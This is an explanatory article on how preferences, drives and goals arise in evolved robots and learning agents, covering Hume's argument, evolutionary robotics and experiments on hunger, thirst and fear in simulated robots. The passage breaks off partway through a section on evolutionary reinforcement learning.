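# Goals, drives and theory of mind in evolved robots and trained agents

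## What it means for a machine to want something

Research on motivation in artificial agents examines why a robot or computer program favours one outcome over another, and how it came to do so. An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a wheeled robot, a simulated animal or a trained neural network. Engineers often write an agent's preferences by hand, but researchers have also let them arise through artificial evolution, which breeds robot designs over many generations, or through learning, which adjusts a single agent by trial and error. The field draws on philosophy, machine learning and the study of animal behaviour, and researchers still disagree about whether a machine that behaves purposefully must have anything that should be called a want.

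### What a perfect map leaves out

A warehouse robot might have a perfect map, a working planner and a complete account of what each of its actions would cause. It can predict that turning left leads to the charging dock in forty seconds, turning right leads to the loading bay, and staying put leaves it with a flat battery by evening. These predictions alone don't determine which action it takes. The robot could pick at random or take the first action in its list, but to choose an action because of what it leads to, it needs some ranking of the outcomes.

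*Motivation as a tool for designing lifelong learning robots* (Romero, Bellas and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that predicts the state each of its possible actions would lead to, gives each predicted state a utility (a number for how well that state serves the robot's purposes), and takes the action whose predicted state has the highest utility. The predictions come from a world model and the utilities from a separate utility model, so designers who improve the world model still need another way to get the utilities.

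In steps, the argument runs:

1. A prediction links an action to an outcome: if the robot does A, X follows.
2. A complete set of predictions gives such a link for every available action, and ranks none of the outcomes.
3. To choose A over B because of where they lead, the robot has to treat X as preferable to Y.
4. That preference is not a further prediction, so more or better predictions cannot supply it. It must come from something else in the agent, or from whatever made the agent.

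This is David Hume's argument applied to a robot instead of a person. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. He described two uses of reason. One is demonstration, as in arithmetic, but a merchant adds up his accounts only because he means to pay a debt or go to market. The other is finding out what causes what, but a causal connection cannot concern us if we are indifferent to both the cause and the effect. For Hume, the impulse to act comes from a passion, his word for desires, aversions and emotions alike, and reasoning directs the impulse towards whatever would satisfy it.

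Hume also saw that a person who wants something only as a means stops wanting it on learning that it will not work. Similarly, a robot that heads for a dock to recharge should stop seeking the dock once it learns that the dock has no power, though it should still prefer a charged battery. Hume also argued that a passion represents nothing outside itself, and so cannot be false or contrary to reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Moral Philosophy*, interpreters dispute both how to read that further argument and whether it is sound. The warehouse robot example relies only on the more modest point about causal knowledge, which is largely an empirical claim about psychology in the case of human beings but is visible in the design of a planning robot.

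The argument applies only to agents that choose by comparing outcomes. A robot whose bump sensor simply reverses its motors compares nothing, so step 4 applies to the engineer, who preferred an undamaged machine, and not to the robot.

### Preferences from selection and from reward

Evolutionary robotics mostly replaces that engineer with variation and selection. ISAL, the International Society for Artificial Life, traces the first well-known instance to Karl Sims, who evolved moving creatures made of simulated blocks and published them in 1994. The survey article *Evolutionary robotics* describes the usual cycle. The computer generates a population of random genomes, each a string of code. It translates each genome into part of the robot's body or into a controller, the program or neural network that turns sensor readings into actions. The robot then runs in its environment for a while,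 and the computer calculates a fitness score from its behavior. Genomes with higher scores are more likely to become parents. Their offspring inherit the code with random changes (mutation) and often with stretches swapped between two parents (crossover), and the cycle repeats.

A physical example makes this less abstract. In 1996 Floreano and Mondada, in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, reported evolving controllers on a Khepera, a round two-wheeled robot 55 mm across, without ever using a simulator. Each genome listed the connection weights and thresholds of a small neural network. To get a robot that drove through a winding corridor without hitting the walls, they scored every moment of its run as

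Φ = V (1 − √Δv) (1 − i)

where V is the average speed of the two wheels, Δv the difference between their speeds, and i the reading of whichever proximity sensor is most active, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The three factors favour speed, straightness and distance from walls, and because they multiply, a robot that fails badly on one gets almost nothing for the others. Good drivers appeared in under 100 generations of about 40 minutes each, so in less than three days.

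The straightness factor is meant to keep robots from scoring well without crossing the floor. Inman Harvey, who worked on evolved robots at the University of Sussex, explains in *Evolution and the Origins of the Rational*, an essay from the mid-2000s, that if experimenters score a robot by how far it travels in a fixed time, evolution tends to produce a robot that spins rapidly in a tight circle. Harvey also stresses that no individual robot gets any feedback about its score, so how well it does depends on the nature it inherits.

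Reinforcement learning, by contrast, changes the agent during its own lifetime. After each action the learner receives a number, the reward, and adjusts its policy (its rule for picking an action in each situation) so that more reward follows over time. Since an action may pay off only much later, many methods also estimate the value of each situation, meaning the total reward to expect from there onwards, with distant rewards counting for less. A standard correction to that estimate is

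V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

Here s is the situation the agent was in, s′ is the one it has moved to, and r is the reward it got on the way; γ, between 0 and 1, discounts future reward, and α sets the size of the correction. If things turn out better than expected, the bracket is positive and the estimate for s rises. Over many trials, value spreads backwards from the food to the doorway next to it, then to the corridor leading to the doorway, and the agent comes to prefer the corridor. Romero and colleagues treat such value functions as one way of filling in the utility model of a planning robot. They add that reinforcement learning normally assumes a designer who knows the robot's surroundings and fixes the goal in advance. The agent therefore learns how to get a reward that someone else has defined.

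### Four things called a goal

People use the word "goal" for several different parts of this machinery. *When we speak about entities 'wanting' things, or having 'goal-directed behaviour'*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, suggests that people confuse these parts because the actors they deal with most are built much like themselves, so features that can exist separately nearly always appear together. Robots are useful for distinguishing these features because an engineer can install one without the others.

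Suppose a robot forages in a walled yard for orange pellets that recharge its battery. It is the product of many generations of evolution, and it also learns. Four things in this set-up could be considered its goal.

| Sense of "goal" | Where it is found | In the foraging robot |
|---|---|---|
| The selector's criterion | In the process that decides which robots leave copies | Pellets eaten in a ten-minute trial |
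| The learner's reward | In a signal that reaches the learning rule | One point whenever the camera registers orange at close range |
| An internal drive | In a state that grows as a bodily variable leaves its preferred level | A "hunger" variable that rises as the battery runs down and turns resting into searching |
| A represented outcome | In a description of a future state that the planner works towards | "At the pile by the north wall" |

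In an ordinary trial, all four coincide. The robot gets hungry, drives to the pile by the north wall, sees orange and eats, and the experimenter's count goes up.

If someone leaves an orange traffic cone in the yard, the robot learns to park beside it and collects reward for the whole trial, while its pellet count stays at zero and its hunger climbs. If the battery is full before the trial begins, the robot's hunger drive switches off and it rests, although every further pellet would have improved its chance of leaving copies. If the pile is moved overnight, the robot still sets off for the north wall, even though reaching it will bring neither food nor reward. And if the experimenter leaves for good after the last generation, there is no longer a selection criterion, but the robot's hunger, rewards and plans continue exactly as before.

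*Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) discusses a similar case in nature, freshwater plankton that change their depth over the day. Experiments with lamps show that the movement tracks light, so it is fair to describe its goal as keeping the light level steady. Selection probably favoured the movement for something that goes along with light, most likely avoiding predators, but the plankton still move under a lamp in a tank without predators.

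Romero and colleagues use the difference between drives and outcomes to design robots for surroundings the designer cannot know in advance. The designer cannot specify an outcome such as "plugged into that wall socket", but can give the robot a need, such as energy, and a drive that measures how far the robot is from meeting it. The robot then has to discover which states of the world reduce the drive. Those states may differ from one building to another, so one need can give rise to many goals.

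Floreano and Mondada had already evolved robots with a useful behaviour that the criterion did not directly select for. They gave their Khepera a simulated battery that ran flat after 50 time steps, painted a black recharging patch in one corner of a small arena, and set a tower of lamps above it. They also simplified the score to Φ = V(1 − i), which was higher for robots that moved fast and kept away from walls. The score had no term for recharging, and a robot scored nothing while it stood on the patch. Even so, evolution produced robots that travelled about the arena and came back periodically to recharge. Recharging raised a robot's total because the score accumulated at each step and a recharged robot could live for 150 steps instead of 50. The robots received no reward, since their connection weights stayed fixed for life.

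### Purpose without an inner goal

Some researchers would object to saying that the homing robots wanted to recharge, on the grounds that the word "wanted" adds nothing or suggests a part that nobody will find inside the machine.

Harvey gives the most careful version of this position within evolutionary robotics. He starts from a toy vehicle designed by Valentino Braitenberg, with two light sensors in front and a motor for each rear wheel. Each sensor speeds up the wheel on the opposite side. Light from the left makes the right wheel turn faster, so the vehicle turns left towards the lamp. If someone moves the lamp, the vehicle follows it. An onlooker will say that the vehicle seeks light, although its wiring consists only of two connections from sensors to motors, neither of which is a goal.

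He makes the same point with a clock. Its purpose is to keep time, but a full description of its weights, cogs and pendulum includes no timekeeping component. He thinks that researchers who look for a "planning module" in a brain are making the same mistake as someone who looks for a timekeeping component in a clock. The evolved networks that he and others analysed typically had no recognisable modules for perceiving or planning and no obvious internal representations of external objects. In his view, a network has internal representations only relative to some way of dividing it into parts that pass messages to one another. An evolved network can be divided in many ways, with little reason to prefer one over another.

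Harvey does not deny that evolved creatures want things. He writes that Darwinian evolution shows how a "want" can come from an "is", and he is content to describe organisms, and with some caution robots, as having goals and desires. He objects to using those words for pieces of mechanism. A more radical position is that purposive behaviour is a bundle of reflexes that selection has tuned until they look purposeful, and that scientists could stop talking about goals. In *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (1989), a debate between three scientists and three philosophers, David McFarland doubted that the scientific study of animal behaviour needs the concept of goal-directed behaviour. The question is still open. In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) still call goal-directedness in biology philosophically problematic, and Wong (2025) complains that much of the literature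 on artificial agents assumes that they can act, with no discussion of how that is possible.

Watching a robot in the conditions it evolved for will not settle the question, because a good reflex and a good goal-seeker look alike there. Their behaviour diverges when conditions change. Okasha takes from the philosopher Ernest Nagel two marks of a goal-directed system. Plasticity means that it can reach the same end from different starting points and by different routes. Persistence means that it makes up for disturbances and stays on course. Braitenberg's vehicle has a little of both, as Harvey would be quick to say. Two further changes ask more of it:

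- *Change the body's needs.* With a full battery, the vehicle drives at the lamp just as hard as with an empty one. A robot whose behaviour serves its energy supply should lose interest.
- *Change the world.* Move the charger away from the lamp, and a robot that merely steers for light whenever its battery is low will sit under the lamp until it stops. A robot that pursues recharging itself should search elsewhere, or learn.

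Floreano and Mondada's robots meet the standard of bodily need fairly well. Their networks took in the battery level, and the two researchers report that an internal map nobody had designed let the robot choose its path based on its location and remaining energy. This is more than attraction to light, but it is harder to say whether the robot was pursuing the charger itself, since the lamps stood over the charger throughout evolution.

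It also matters whether the individual or the population adapts. Floreano, in *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments*, found that a population of such battery-homing robots re-adapted very rapidly to important changes in its surroundings by evolving further. A lineage can recover quickly from a change that leaves every individual in it stuck, so we can infer little from such a result about what any one robot was pursuing.

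If an individual robot passes these tests, that is evidence against the view that reflexes are enough. It is much weaker evidence against Harvey's view that adaptive behaviour needs no labelled parts. As proof, he cites evolved robots that relearned which landmark marked their target after experimenters changed it, and another that recovered after its visual field was inverted. Harvey and proponents of inner goals still disagree on a narrower question that is easier to test, which is whether a robot does better with a separable component that ranks outcomes, one that an experimenter could remove or alter without changing the rest. Experimenters can evolve robots with and without such a component under the same selection and compare them.

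In a survey of the past century of artificial intelligence, Harvey (2024) wrote that the field has overwhelmingly built tools for people to use, and that such tools have no agency or motivations of their own.

### Wants in other minds

An agent that lives among other agents can also use the idea of a want to predict what they will do. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to predict others' behavior by attributing to them wants and beliefs that may differ from one's own. The term comes from David Premack and Guy Woodruff, who asked in a 1978 paper whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. They showed an adult chimpanzee called Sarah short films of a person facing a problem, such as a man trying to reach bananas, and then offered her photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as a stick. She usually picked the solution, and Premack and Woodruff concluded that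 she understood what the man was trying to do.

Critics pointed out that Sarah could have succeeded by thinking about bananas and sticks, without considering the man's mind. A better test needed a case in which the other individual's belief is wrong, so that the facts and the belief lead to different predictions. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built such a test for children in 1983. A boy called Maxi puts some chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to another cupboard. The experimenter then asks the child where Maxi will look when he comes back. A child who keeps track of Maxi's belief points to the old cupboard, while one who considers only the facts points to the new one. Most three-year-olds fail tests of this kind, and most children pass them by about five.

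Attributions can nest, and researchers call each level an order. "She wants the food" is first-order theory of mind, because it describes one other mind's attitude to the world. "She thinks I want the food" is second-order, and "she thinks I believe she wants the food" is third-order. Each order adds a mental state to keep track of, and people lose track after a few.

The false-belief test focuses on belief, but predicting what Maxi will do also requires knowing what he wants. If he thinks the chocolate is in the old cupboard, he will go there if he wants chocolate and stay away if he wants to avoid it. Another agent's beliefs are like the warehouse robot's map in that they show which action leads where, but a mind-reader can't predict the agent's choice without also knowing how it ranks the places. A mind-reader who considered only Maxi's wants would wrongly predict that he will go straight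 to the chocolate's real location, which he has no way of knowing. In *Goals and Targets*, Butterfill (2021) dates infants' sensitivity to other people's actions to early in the first year of life, long before children pass Maxi's test. He treats it as an unsolved puzzle why some, but not all, of infants' goal tracking seems limited by their own abilities.

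## Robots evolved with and without hunger, thirst and fear

To predict whether an animal will head for food or water, an observer needs some idea of how hungry and thirsty it is. A robot choosing between the two could use the same information about itself. From about 2001 onwards, several research groups tested how much this information helps. They evolved simulated creatures with and without an internal signal for hunger, thirst or fear, and compared how well each kind survived.

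### A drive as a distance

Homeostasis is the upkeep of bodily variables, such as temperature or blood sugar, close to their preferred levels, which physiologists call setpoints. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, joined this old idea to reinforcement learning. They picture the state of the body as a point in a space with one axis for each variable, and define the drive as the distance from that point to the setpoint:

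D(H) = ( Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the present level of variable i and hᵢ* its preferred level, while n and m determine how steeply the drive rises as shortages grow. If both equal 2, D is ordinary straight-line distance. The reward for an outcome that changes the body by K, such as a meal, is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose an agent has energy 3 and water 6, and the preferred level of each is 10. It is 7 short of energy and 4 short of water, so its drive is √(49 + 16) = 8.06. Two units of food would reduce the drive to √(25 + 16) = 6.40, a reward of 1.66. Two units of water would reduce it only to √(49 + 4) = 7.28, a reward of 0.78, so the agent eats. Eating two more units still brings a larger reward than drinking. With energy now at 7 and water at 6, food would bring a reward of 0.88 and water 1.39, so the agent drinks, without needing a separate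 rule for when to switch.

If the agent simply added up its two shortages (n = m = 1), its drive would be 11, and food and water would each bring it down to 9, so the agent would have no reason to prefer either. Squaring makes the larger shortage count for more. Keramati and Gutkin also require n > m > 1 so that the reward matches several facts about animals. One is that food is worth more to a hungrier animal. Straight-line distance does not capture this when hunger is the only need, since two units of food are then worth exactly 2 whether the agent is seven units short or three. With n = 4 and m = 2, they are worth 24 to an agent seven units short and 8 to an agent three units short. Another fact is that thirst makes food less rewarding. This already happens in the worked example, where the food would have been worth 2 instead of 1.66 to an agent with a full store of water. Because each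 further unit of food adds less reward than the one before, the agent also prefers a steady supply to a gamble with the same average.

A learner that collects this reward will also keep its body near the setpoint, provided that it discounts the future. Without discounting, the rewards along any path add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, because everything in between cancels. An agent that nearly starved and then recovered would score as well as one that stayed comfortable throughout. With a discount factor γ below 1, the total over an endless run becomes

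Σ γᵗ rₜ = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

and the agent gets the most reward by keeping the discounted sum of its later drives as low as possible. Keramati and Gutkin prove the same equivalence in continuous time, and offer it as a reason why animals discount at all.

Keramati and Gutkin suppose that an animal uses taste and smell to estimate how much a meal will reduce its drive, because digestion takes too long. This would explain why animals seek out saccharin, a sweetener with no calories. It would also explain an older experiment in which thirsty animals learned to work a key for water in the mouth but not for the same water delivered straight to the stomach. The estimate can fail to match the need, as happened with the orange cone and the foraging robot. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, a 2023 paper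 in which proponents apply the theory to salt craving, notes that it is also unclear how to observe the drive itself in a brain, since a neural signal that seems to carry the drive may only carry the state of the body.

The theory takes the setpoints and the shape of the drive as given. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution could have tuned them, but their simulated agents learn rather than evolve. More than a decade earlier, evolutionary experiments had begun to address the separate question of whether a lineage gains anything by connecting a drive signal to behaviour.

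### Energy and mates in a row of cells

*Alife Model of Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior*, by Burtsev, Red'ko and Gusarev (2001), simulates a population of agents that need energy and mates. Their world is a row of 900 cells in which patches of grass appear at random and last for 20 time steps. An agent sees its own cell and the two beside it. At each step it rests, moves left or right, jumps several cells in a random direction, eats, or tries to mate with the neighbour on its left or right.

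Every action uses energy. If resting for one step uses 1 unit, eating uses 2, moving 4, and jumping or attempting to mate 20. A portion of grass supplies 200 units, and each child receives 1,000 units from its parents at birth. An agent dies when its energy reaches zero. Burtsev and colleagues set no fitness score, so a genome spreads only if its carriers stay alive and mate.

They gave each agent two motivations, both calculated from its energy store R:

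hunger: M_E = max( (R₀ − R) / R₀ , 0 )

readiness to mate: M_R = min( R / R₁ , 1 )

with R₀ at 10,000 units and R₁ at 5,000. An agent down to 1,000 units has a hunger of 0.9 and a readiness to mate of 0.2. At 8,000 units its hunger is 0.2 and its readiness to mate is 1.

These two numbers are among the nine inputs to the agent's neural network. Three other inputs represent grass in the visible cells, two represent the presence of neighbours, and two represent how ready those neighbours are to mate, which shows as a colour. Every input connects to each of seven neurons, one per action, and the agent performs the action whose neuron has the highest output. The genome lists the 63 connection weights. A child takes each weight from either parent at random, with a small random change.

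The 200 founders all had the same weights, which gave them a few instincts: eat grass or step towards it, try to mate with any neighbour, and jump away when hemmed in on both sides. Burtsev and colleagues designed the hunger signal by hand, but the weights from the two motivation inputs started at zero, so any influence the signal had on behaviour had to evolve.

For comparison, they ran populations with the motivation inputs suppressed, at three levels of food. When grass appeared in a given cell with a probability of 1 in 2,000 per step, both populations died out. At 1 in 20, both survived, and the population with motivations ended up larger. At 1 in 200, only the population with motivations survived.

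The agents' evolved behaviour may explain this. Agents without motivations followed three rules: go to grass and eat it if any is in view, try to mate with any neighbour, and rest if nothing is in view. The founders already had the first two rules, so only resting was new. These agents therefore tried to mate even when they had very little energy left. Agents with motivations followed the same three rules, but they did not mate when their energy was low, and when it was high they mostly sought mates and ate only occasionally.

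Burtsev and colleagues call this a two-level hierarchy, with motivations controlling simple reflexes. That seems a fair description of the behaviour, but the network has only one layer, in which the hunger and grass inputs connect to the same neurons. Hunger can act as a higher level because it changes slowly and affects every action at once. For instance, a strong negative weight from hunger to the mating neurons would keep the agent from mating for as long as the shortage lasted, whichever other agent was in the next cell.

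The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of motivation, because suppressing two inputs also puts 14 of the 63 weights out of use. Neighbours see an agent's readiness to mate as a colour. If suppressing the motivation also blanked that colour, the comparison agents lost a way to tell promising partners from unpromising ones, in a world where a failed attempt sets an agent back as much as five moves. The published population curves are examples, given without the number of repeated runs, so it is hard to know how reliably the two populations separated at the intermediate level of food.

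### Hunger and thirst in four environments

Domenico Parisi's group at the Institute of Cognitive Sciences and Technologies in Rome studied when a hunger signal is worth having, and found some environments in which it is not. In *Input from the External Environment and Input from within the Body*, Saglimbeni and Parisi (2011) evolved simulated versions of the Khepera, the robot that Floreano and Mondada had used. Each robot has stores of energy and water that start full and drain at a fixed rate, and the trial ends if either runs out. The robot refills them by driving over food and water tokens in a walled arena, and a new token then appears elsewhere.

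The basic robot has a network with four inputs, two for food on its left and right and two for water. These feed four hidden units (units between input and output), which set the speeds of the two wheels. In a second population, Saglimbeni and Parisi added two inputs for the levels of the energy and water stores. They evolved 100 robots at a time for 1,000 generations. Each robot went through ten trials of at most 1,500 steps, and its fitness was the total number of steps it stayed alive. The best 20 robots each produced five mutated copies. They repeated every evolution ten times in each of four environments, starting from new random robots each time.

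| Environment | Food and water | Did the signals lengthen life? | Choices of the robots that had them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Five tokens of each, scattered | No | The nearest token, almost regardless of the stores |
| Unbalanced | Five tokens of one, one of the other, scattered | No | A lean towards the scarcer resource, stronger when they needed it |
| Seasonal | As in the unbalanced case, with the scarce resource changing for half of the trials | Yes | The nearest token if both stores were equally low, otherwise mostly what they lacked |
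| Patchy | Three tokens of each, in two tight clusters far apart | Yes | Mostly what they lacked, with noisier results |

The choices in the last column come from a separate test. Saglimbeni and Parisi placed each evolved robot in front of one food token and one water token, at 45 degrees to either side, and varied the distances and the levels of the stores.

The pattern arises because the basic robot's simple network has no memory, so the robot always does the same thing when its four sensors give the same readings. This is harmless if the same action is good whatever the levels of its stores. In the balanced arena, a robot that always takes the nearest token ends up with a reasonable mixture, and in the unbalanced one, a fixed preference for the scarcer resource is enough. In the seasonal world, however, a robot that sees one food token and one water token should sometimes take the food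 and sometimes the water, and only the levels of its stores indicate which season it is. In the patchy world, a robot that always takes the nearest token will keep eating in a patch of food until it dies of thirst.

Even in the patchy world, the basic robots evolved a way to get both resources. They drove straight at whichever cluster they could see and spun when they saw none, which carried them back and forth between food and water. Robots with the signals stayed in one cluster until their store of the other resource was nearly empty, and then left. On average they lived longer than the basic robots, but not by much, even though the strategies were quite different.

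In the unbalanced environment, robots with the signals used them, choosing food more often when they were short of energy than when they were short of water. But they lived no longer than robots without the signals. An observer could reasonably say that the robots responded to hunger, but would be wrong to conclude that they could not have managed without it.

In these experiments, the designers supplied the signal for the robot's energy level, and only the response to it evolved. *The evolution of pain* (Acerbi and Parisi, 2007) describes two other simulations from the Rome group. In one, artificial organisms received a pain signal when their bodies were damaged, and evolved to stop looking for food while it lasted, because rest sped up healing. In the other, the organisms' bodies evolved to send pain signals to the nervous system when damage occurred, which shows that selection could produce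 the signal as well as the response, at least in this simple case.

### Choosing what to pursue, and fear

Parisi's group described such results in terms of two levels of behaviour. An organism chooses what to pursue, such as water rather than food, at the strategic, or motivational, level, and does what is needed to get it at the tactical, or cognitive, level. *The other half of the embodied mind* (2011), an overview of the group's robots, adds a simple account of the strategic level, in which the organism pursues whichever motivation is strongest at that moment. A motivation's strength depends partly on lasting facts, such as a body that needs more food than water, and partly on current stimuli from the surroundings or the body.

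The two levels are worth separating because a robot can fail at one and not the other. It may turn to food at the right moment but be poor at finding it, or find food and water easily but go for the wrong one. Saglimbeni and Parisi mention early runs with a predator in which robots tended to leave no offspring if they were bad at finding food or were so afraid of the predator that they didn't look for it. The distinction is useful for describing behaviour, and it explains why a hunger signal can improve a robot's choices without improving its steering. But the levels don't correspond to two parts of the robot. In the hunger and thirst experiment, readings from the stores and from the outside sensors pass through the same four hidden units.

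Parisi and Petrosino (2010) studied fear in robots that had to eat to stay alive while a predator appeared from time to time. A robot that touched the predator died. As in the earlier experiment, the robots were simulated Kheperas with evolved connection weights. The basic network had inputs for the presence and position of food and predator, a layer of internal units, and outputs for movement.

Parisi and Petrosino added an "emotional circuit" in the comparison population. Its units receive activation from the inputs that signal the predator and pass it either to the internal units or directly to the outputs. Unlike the other internal units, they have no bias (a constant added to a unit's activation whatever its inputs), become active only when their activation passes a threshold, and can stay active for some time after the input has gone. The threshold and the rate at which activation fades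 evolved along with the connection weights.

Robots with the emotional circuit lived longer than those without it. They stopped looking for food and fled as soon as the predator appeared, while the others were slower to switch. The overview reports the same advantage when robots had to choose between eating and either drinking, looking for a mate, caring for offspring or resting after an injury. In these experiments the robots also had sensors for internal states such as hunger, thirst or pain where the task required them, so the circuit added to these signals rather than replacing them. The overview gives no figures for lifespan, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

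The overview says that the circuit makes decisions quicker and better, and that the robots really have emotions because their emotional states have a function in their behaviour. A more modest interpretation is that the circuit helps by providing a memory of danger, and "fear" describes what that memory is for. The robots see only what is in front of them, within a limited distance, so a robot that turns to flee will often lose sight of the predator. A network without memory then responds as if the predator had never appeared. Activation that persists would keep the robot moving away for a few more steps.

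### Would any extra wiring have helped?

A robot with a hunger signal or an emotional circuit also has more connections than the robot it competes with. The extra connections might evolve to help with something that has little to do with hunger or fear, such as smoother steering, and the robot would still live longer. Comparing robots with and without the added part can't rule this out by itself.

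Extra network capacity is unlikely to explain the whole effect in Saglimbeni and Parisi's experiment. Their basic network has 24 connections, not counting any biases, and the two bodily signals bring the number to 32. If the eight extra connections were useful in themselves, we would expect at least some gain in the balanced and unbalanced environments, but there was almost none. The gain appeared only where the state of the body ought to matter, and the choice tests show that robots there followed their needs. It is still possible that extra connections help only when the task is hard.

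Saglimbeni and Parisi also tested a rival explanation, that the signals are useful as a record of past behaviour. A low water store and a full energy store, for example, indicate that the robot has recently eaten and not drunk. They evolved robots with no bodily signals but with a memory, in which each hidden unit kept some of its earlier activation and the hidden units also fed back into one another. These robots did better than those without memory in all four environments, including the two where hunger and thirst signals had made no difference. They report that robots with both memory and bodily signals did better still in the seasonal and patchy worlds, but they did not publish the figures for that combination.

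They conclude that memory and motivation are distinct mechanisms: memory improves the approach to tokens, and motivation improves the choice between them. The difference in where each one helps supports this. But the memory robots also show that a richer network can lengthen life everywhere without any information about the body. Their results also weaken the claim that hunger is needed in the seasonal and patchy worlds, because a network that keeps track of what it has eaten can, in principle, estimate its own stores. In those worlds, the robots needed some way to distinguish situations that look alike from outside, and a gauge of their stores is the most direct one.

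The emotional circuit is harder to judge because it adds units, connections, a threshold, persistence and, in some versions, a direct route to the wheels, while the comparison robots have none of these. A better control would have the same number of extra units with the same persistence, but with inputs unrelated to the predator. For hunger, the control would be two extra inputs carrying a constant, a random number or another robot's energy level. If robots did as well with another robot's energy level as with their own, the benefit would come from the wiring alone.

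Later, Pacella, Ponticorvo and colleagues (2017), in *Basic emotions and adaptation. A computational and evolutionary model*, compared five network designs on one task, which helps show what each component contributes. They evolved simulated versions of the humanoid robot iCub to keep or discard a series of identical-looking objects. Most objects were worth keeping in a safe environment and worth discarding in a dangerous one, and a wrong choice brought an electric shock that shortened the robot's life. The robot could tell which environment it was in only from inputs that tracked the outcomes of its recent choices. Across all five designs, the evolved robots first sampled a few objects and then switched to a cautious or a bold pattern, whether or not the network had recurrent connections, which feed activation back into the network. Adding a unit that kept track of time made the decisive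 difference to performance. Without the comparison across designs, readers might have credited a component because it was named after an emotion.

### Switching between needs without a selector

Even if the signals help for the reason the Rome group gives, a robot may not need a mechanism that compares its motivations and picks the strongest. Researchers call the problem of choosing between competing activities "action selection", and many designs for solving it include a component that arbitrates. Seth (1998) left that component out in *Evolving action selection and selective attention without actions, attention, or selection*.

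Seth's animats (simulated animals) consist only of direct links from sensors to motors. The links are always active, and none can shut another off. A genetic algorithm shaped the function by which each link turns a sensor reading into motor output. According to Seth, this minimal design supports the full range of behaviour usually attributed to action selection, although no part of it selects an action. The algorithm scored only the behaviour of the whole animat, so Seth did not have to build each link and then separately work out how to combine them, as people designing by hand tend to do.

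Even an animat this simple can commit itself to one need. As with Braitenberg's vehicle, its apparent decision comes from the movement of its body in the arena. Suppose food is on the left and water on the right, with one set of links turning the animat towards food and another towards water. If the food is slightly closer, its links have a slightly stronger effect, and the animat begins to turn left. That brings the food closer and moves the water towards the edge of view, so the imbalance grows until the animat is heading straight for the food.

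In *The ecology of action selection*, Seth (2007) distinguished the behaviours an observer describes from the mechanisms that produce them. "Eating" and "drinking" are an observer's names for an animal's interactions with its surroundings. Brains, bodies and environments together produce those interactions, and animals do not choose between behaviours as such. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* calls this implicit selection, which can emerge from parallel channels between sensors and actuators without a higher module controlling them.

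This counts against the mechanism that compares the strengths of motivations in *The other half of the embodied mind*, but not against hunger and thirst. If low energy strengthened the links from the food sensors to the wheels, an animat of this kind would turn to food when hungry and to water when thirsty, so it would have drives without a selector. Saglimbeni and Parisi's robots are close to this. Their networks output two wheel speeds and have no list of activities to choose from, yet the robots with bodily signals left the food when they needed water. Burtsev and colleagues' agents do have a selector, because their designers built in the rule that the neuron with the highest output wins.

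*Selective attention enables action selection*, a later study from the Rome institute, supports Seth's main point. It reports that robots evolved to extract as much energy as possible from their food became good at choosing between conflicting actions, even without internal mechanisms specialised for this.

Harvey and the proponents of inner goals disagreed about whether a robot does better with a separable component that ranks outcomes. A hunger signal is separable, since an experimenter can evolve robots without it, and those robots die sooner in the seasonal and patchy worlds. But the signal doesn't rank outcomes by itself. An energy level of 0.3 leads the robot to favour food over water only through the weights that connect the signal to the wheels, and those weights are spread across a network that also steers the robot.

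## Simulated animals that inherit their goals and learn from them

The robots with hunger and thirst signals inherited their responses to those signals. An animal whose surroundings change faster than its lineage can evolve would do better to learn during its own life. To do so, it needs a way to tell whether its last action improved its situation. In the early 1990s, David Ackley and Michael Littman at Bellcore built a simulated world in which animals inherit this way of judging their actions.

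### A learner with no teacher

Most learning programs get the right answers from a teacher or a reward from an engineer. An animal in the wild has neither, and selection depends only on births and deaths. An animal cannot learn from its own death, and a birth does not indicate which of the thousands of actions before it were useful. A lineage can learn from death, because the survivors' genes remain, but only slowly. In Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control*, a book about machines that evolve and adapt, Ackley recalls looking for the least informative teacher he could find and settling on death.

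Ackley and Littman described their answer, evolutionary reinforcement learning, in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992). Each animal has two small neural networks. The action network turns what the animal senses into a movement, and the evaluation network turns the same information into a single number for how good the situation is. They work together as follows:

1. The genome specifies the starting weights of the action network and all the weights of the evaluation network.
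2. At each time step, the evaluation network scores the animal's present situation.
3. The animal compares this score with the one from the step before. If the score has risen, learning makes the last action more likely in the situation that prompted it. If the score has fallen, learning makes that action less likely.
4. The action network picks the next movement partly at random, so the animal sometimes tries something new.
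5. Offspring inherit the genome with mutations. They do not inherit what their parents learned.

The evaluation network never changes during the animal's life, so it acts as an inherited goal. The learning signal has the same form as Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic reward, except that selection shapes the evaluation.

### Plants, predators and trees

Ackley and Littman did not report many of their world's settings, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) chose their own when they rebuilt it for *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*. The rebuilt world is a grid of 100 by 100 cells containing agents, carnivores, plants, trees and walls. An agent can store up to 100 units of energy and loses 0.3 with each move, so a full store lasts about 330 moves. A plant supplies 100 units, and meat from a corpse supplies 50. An agent needs at least 60 units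 to reproduce, and doing so uses 50. Health runs from 0 to 1, and each carnivore attack or collision with a wall reduces it by 0.1. Carnivores cannot see an agent in a tree, but the agent cannot eat or travel until it climbs down.

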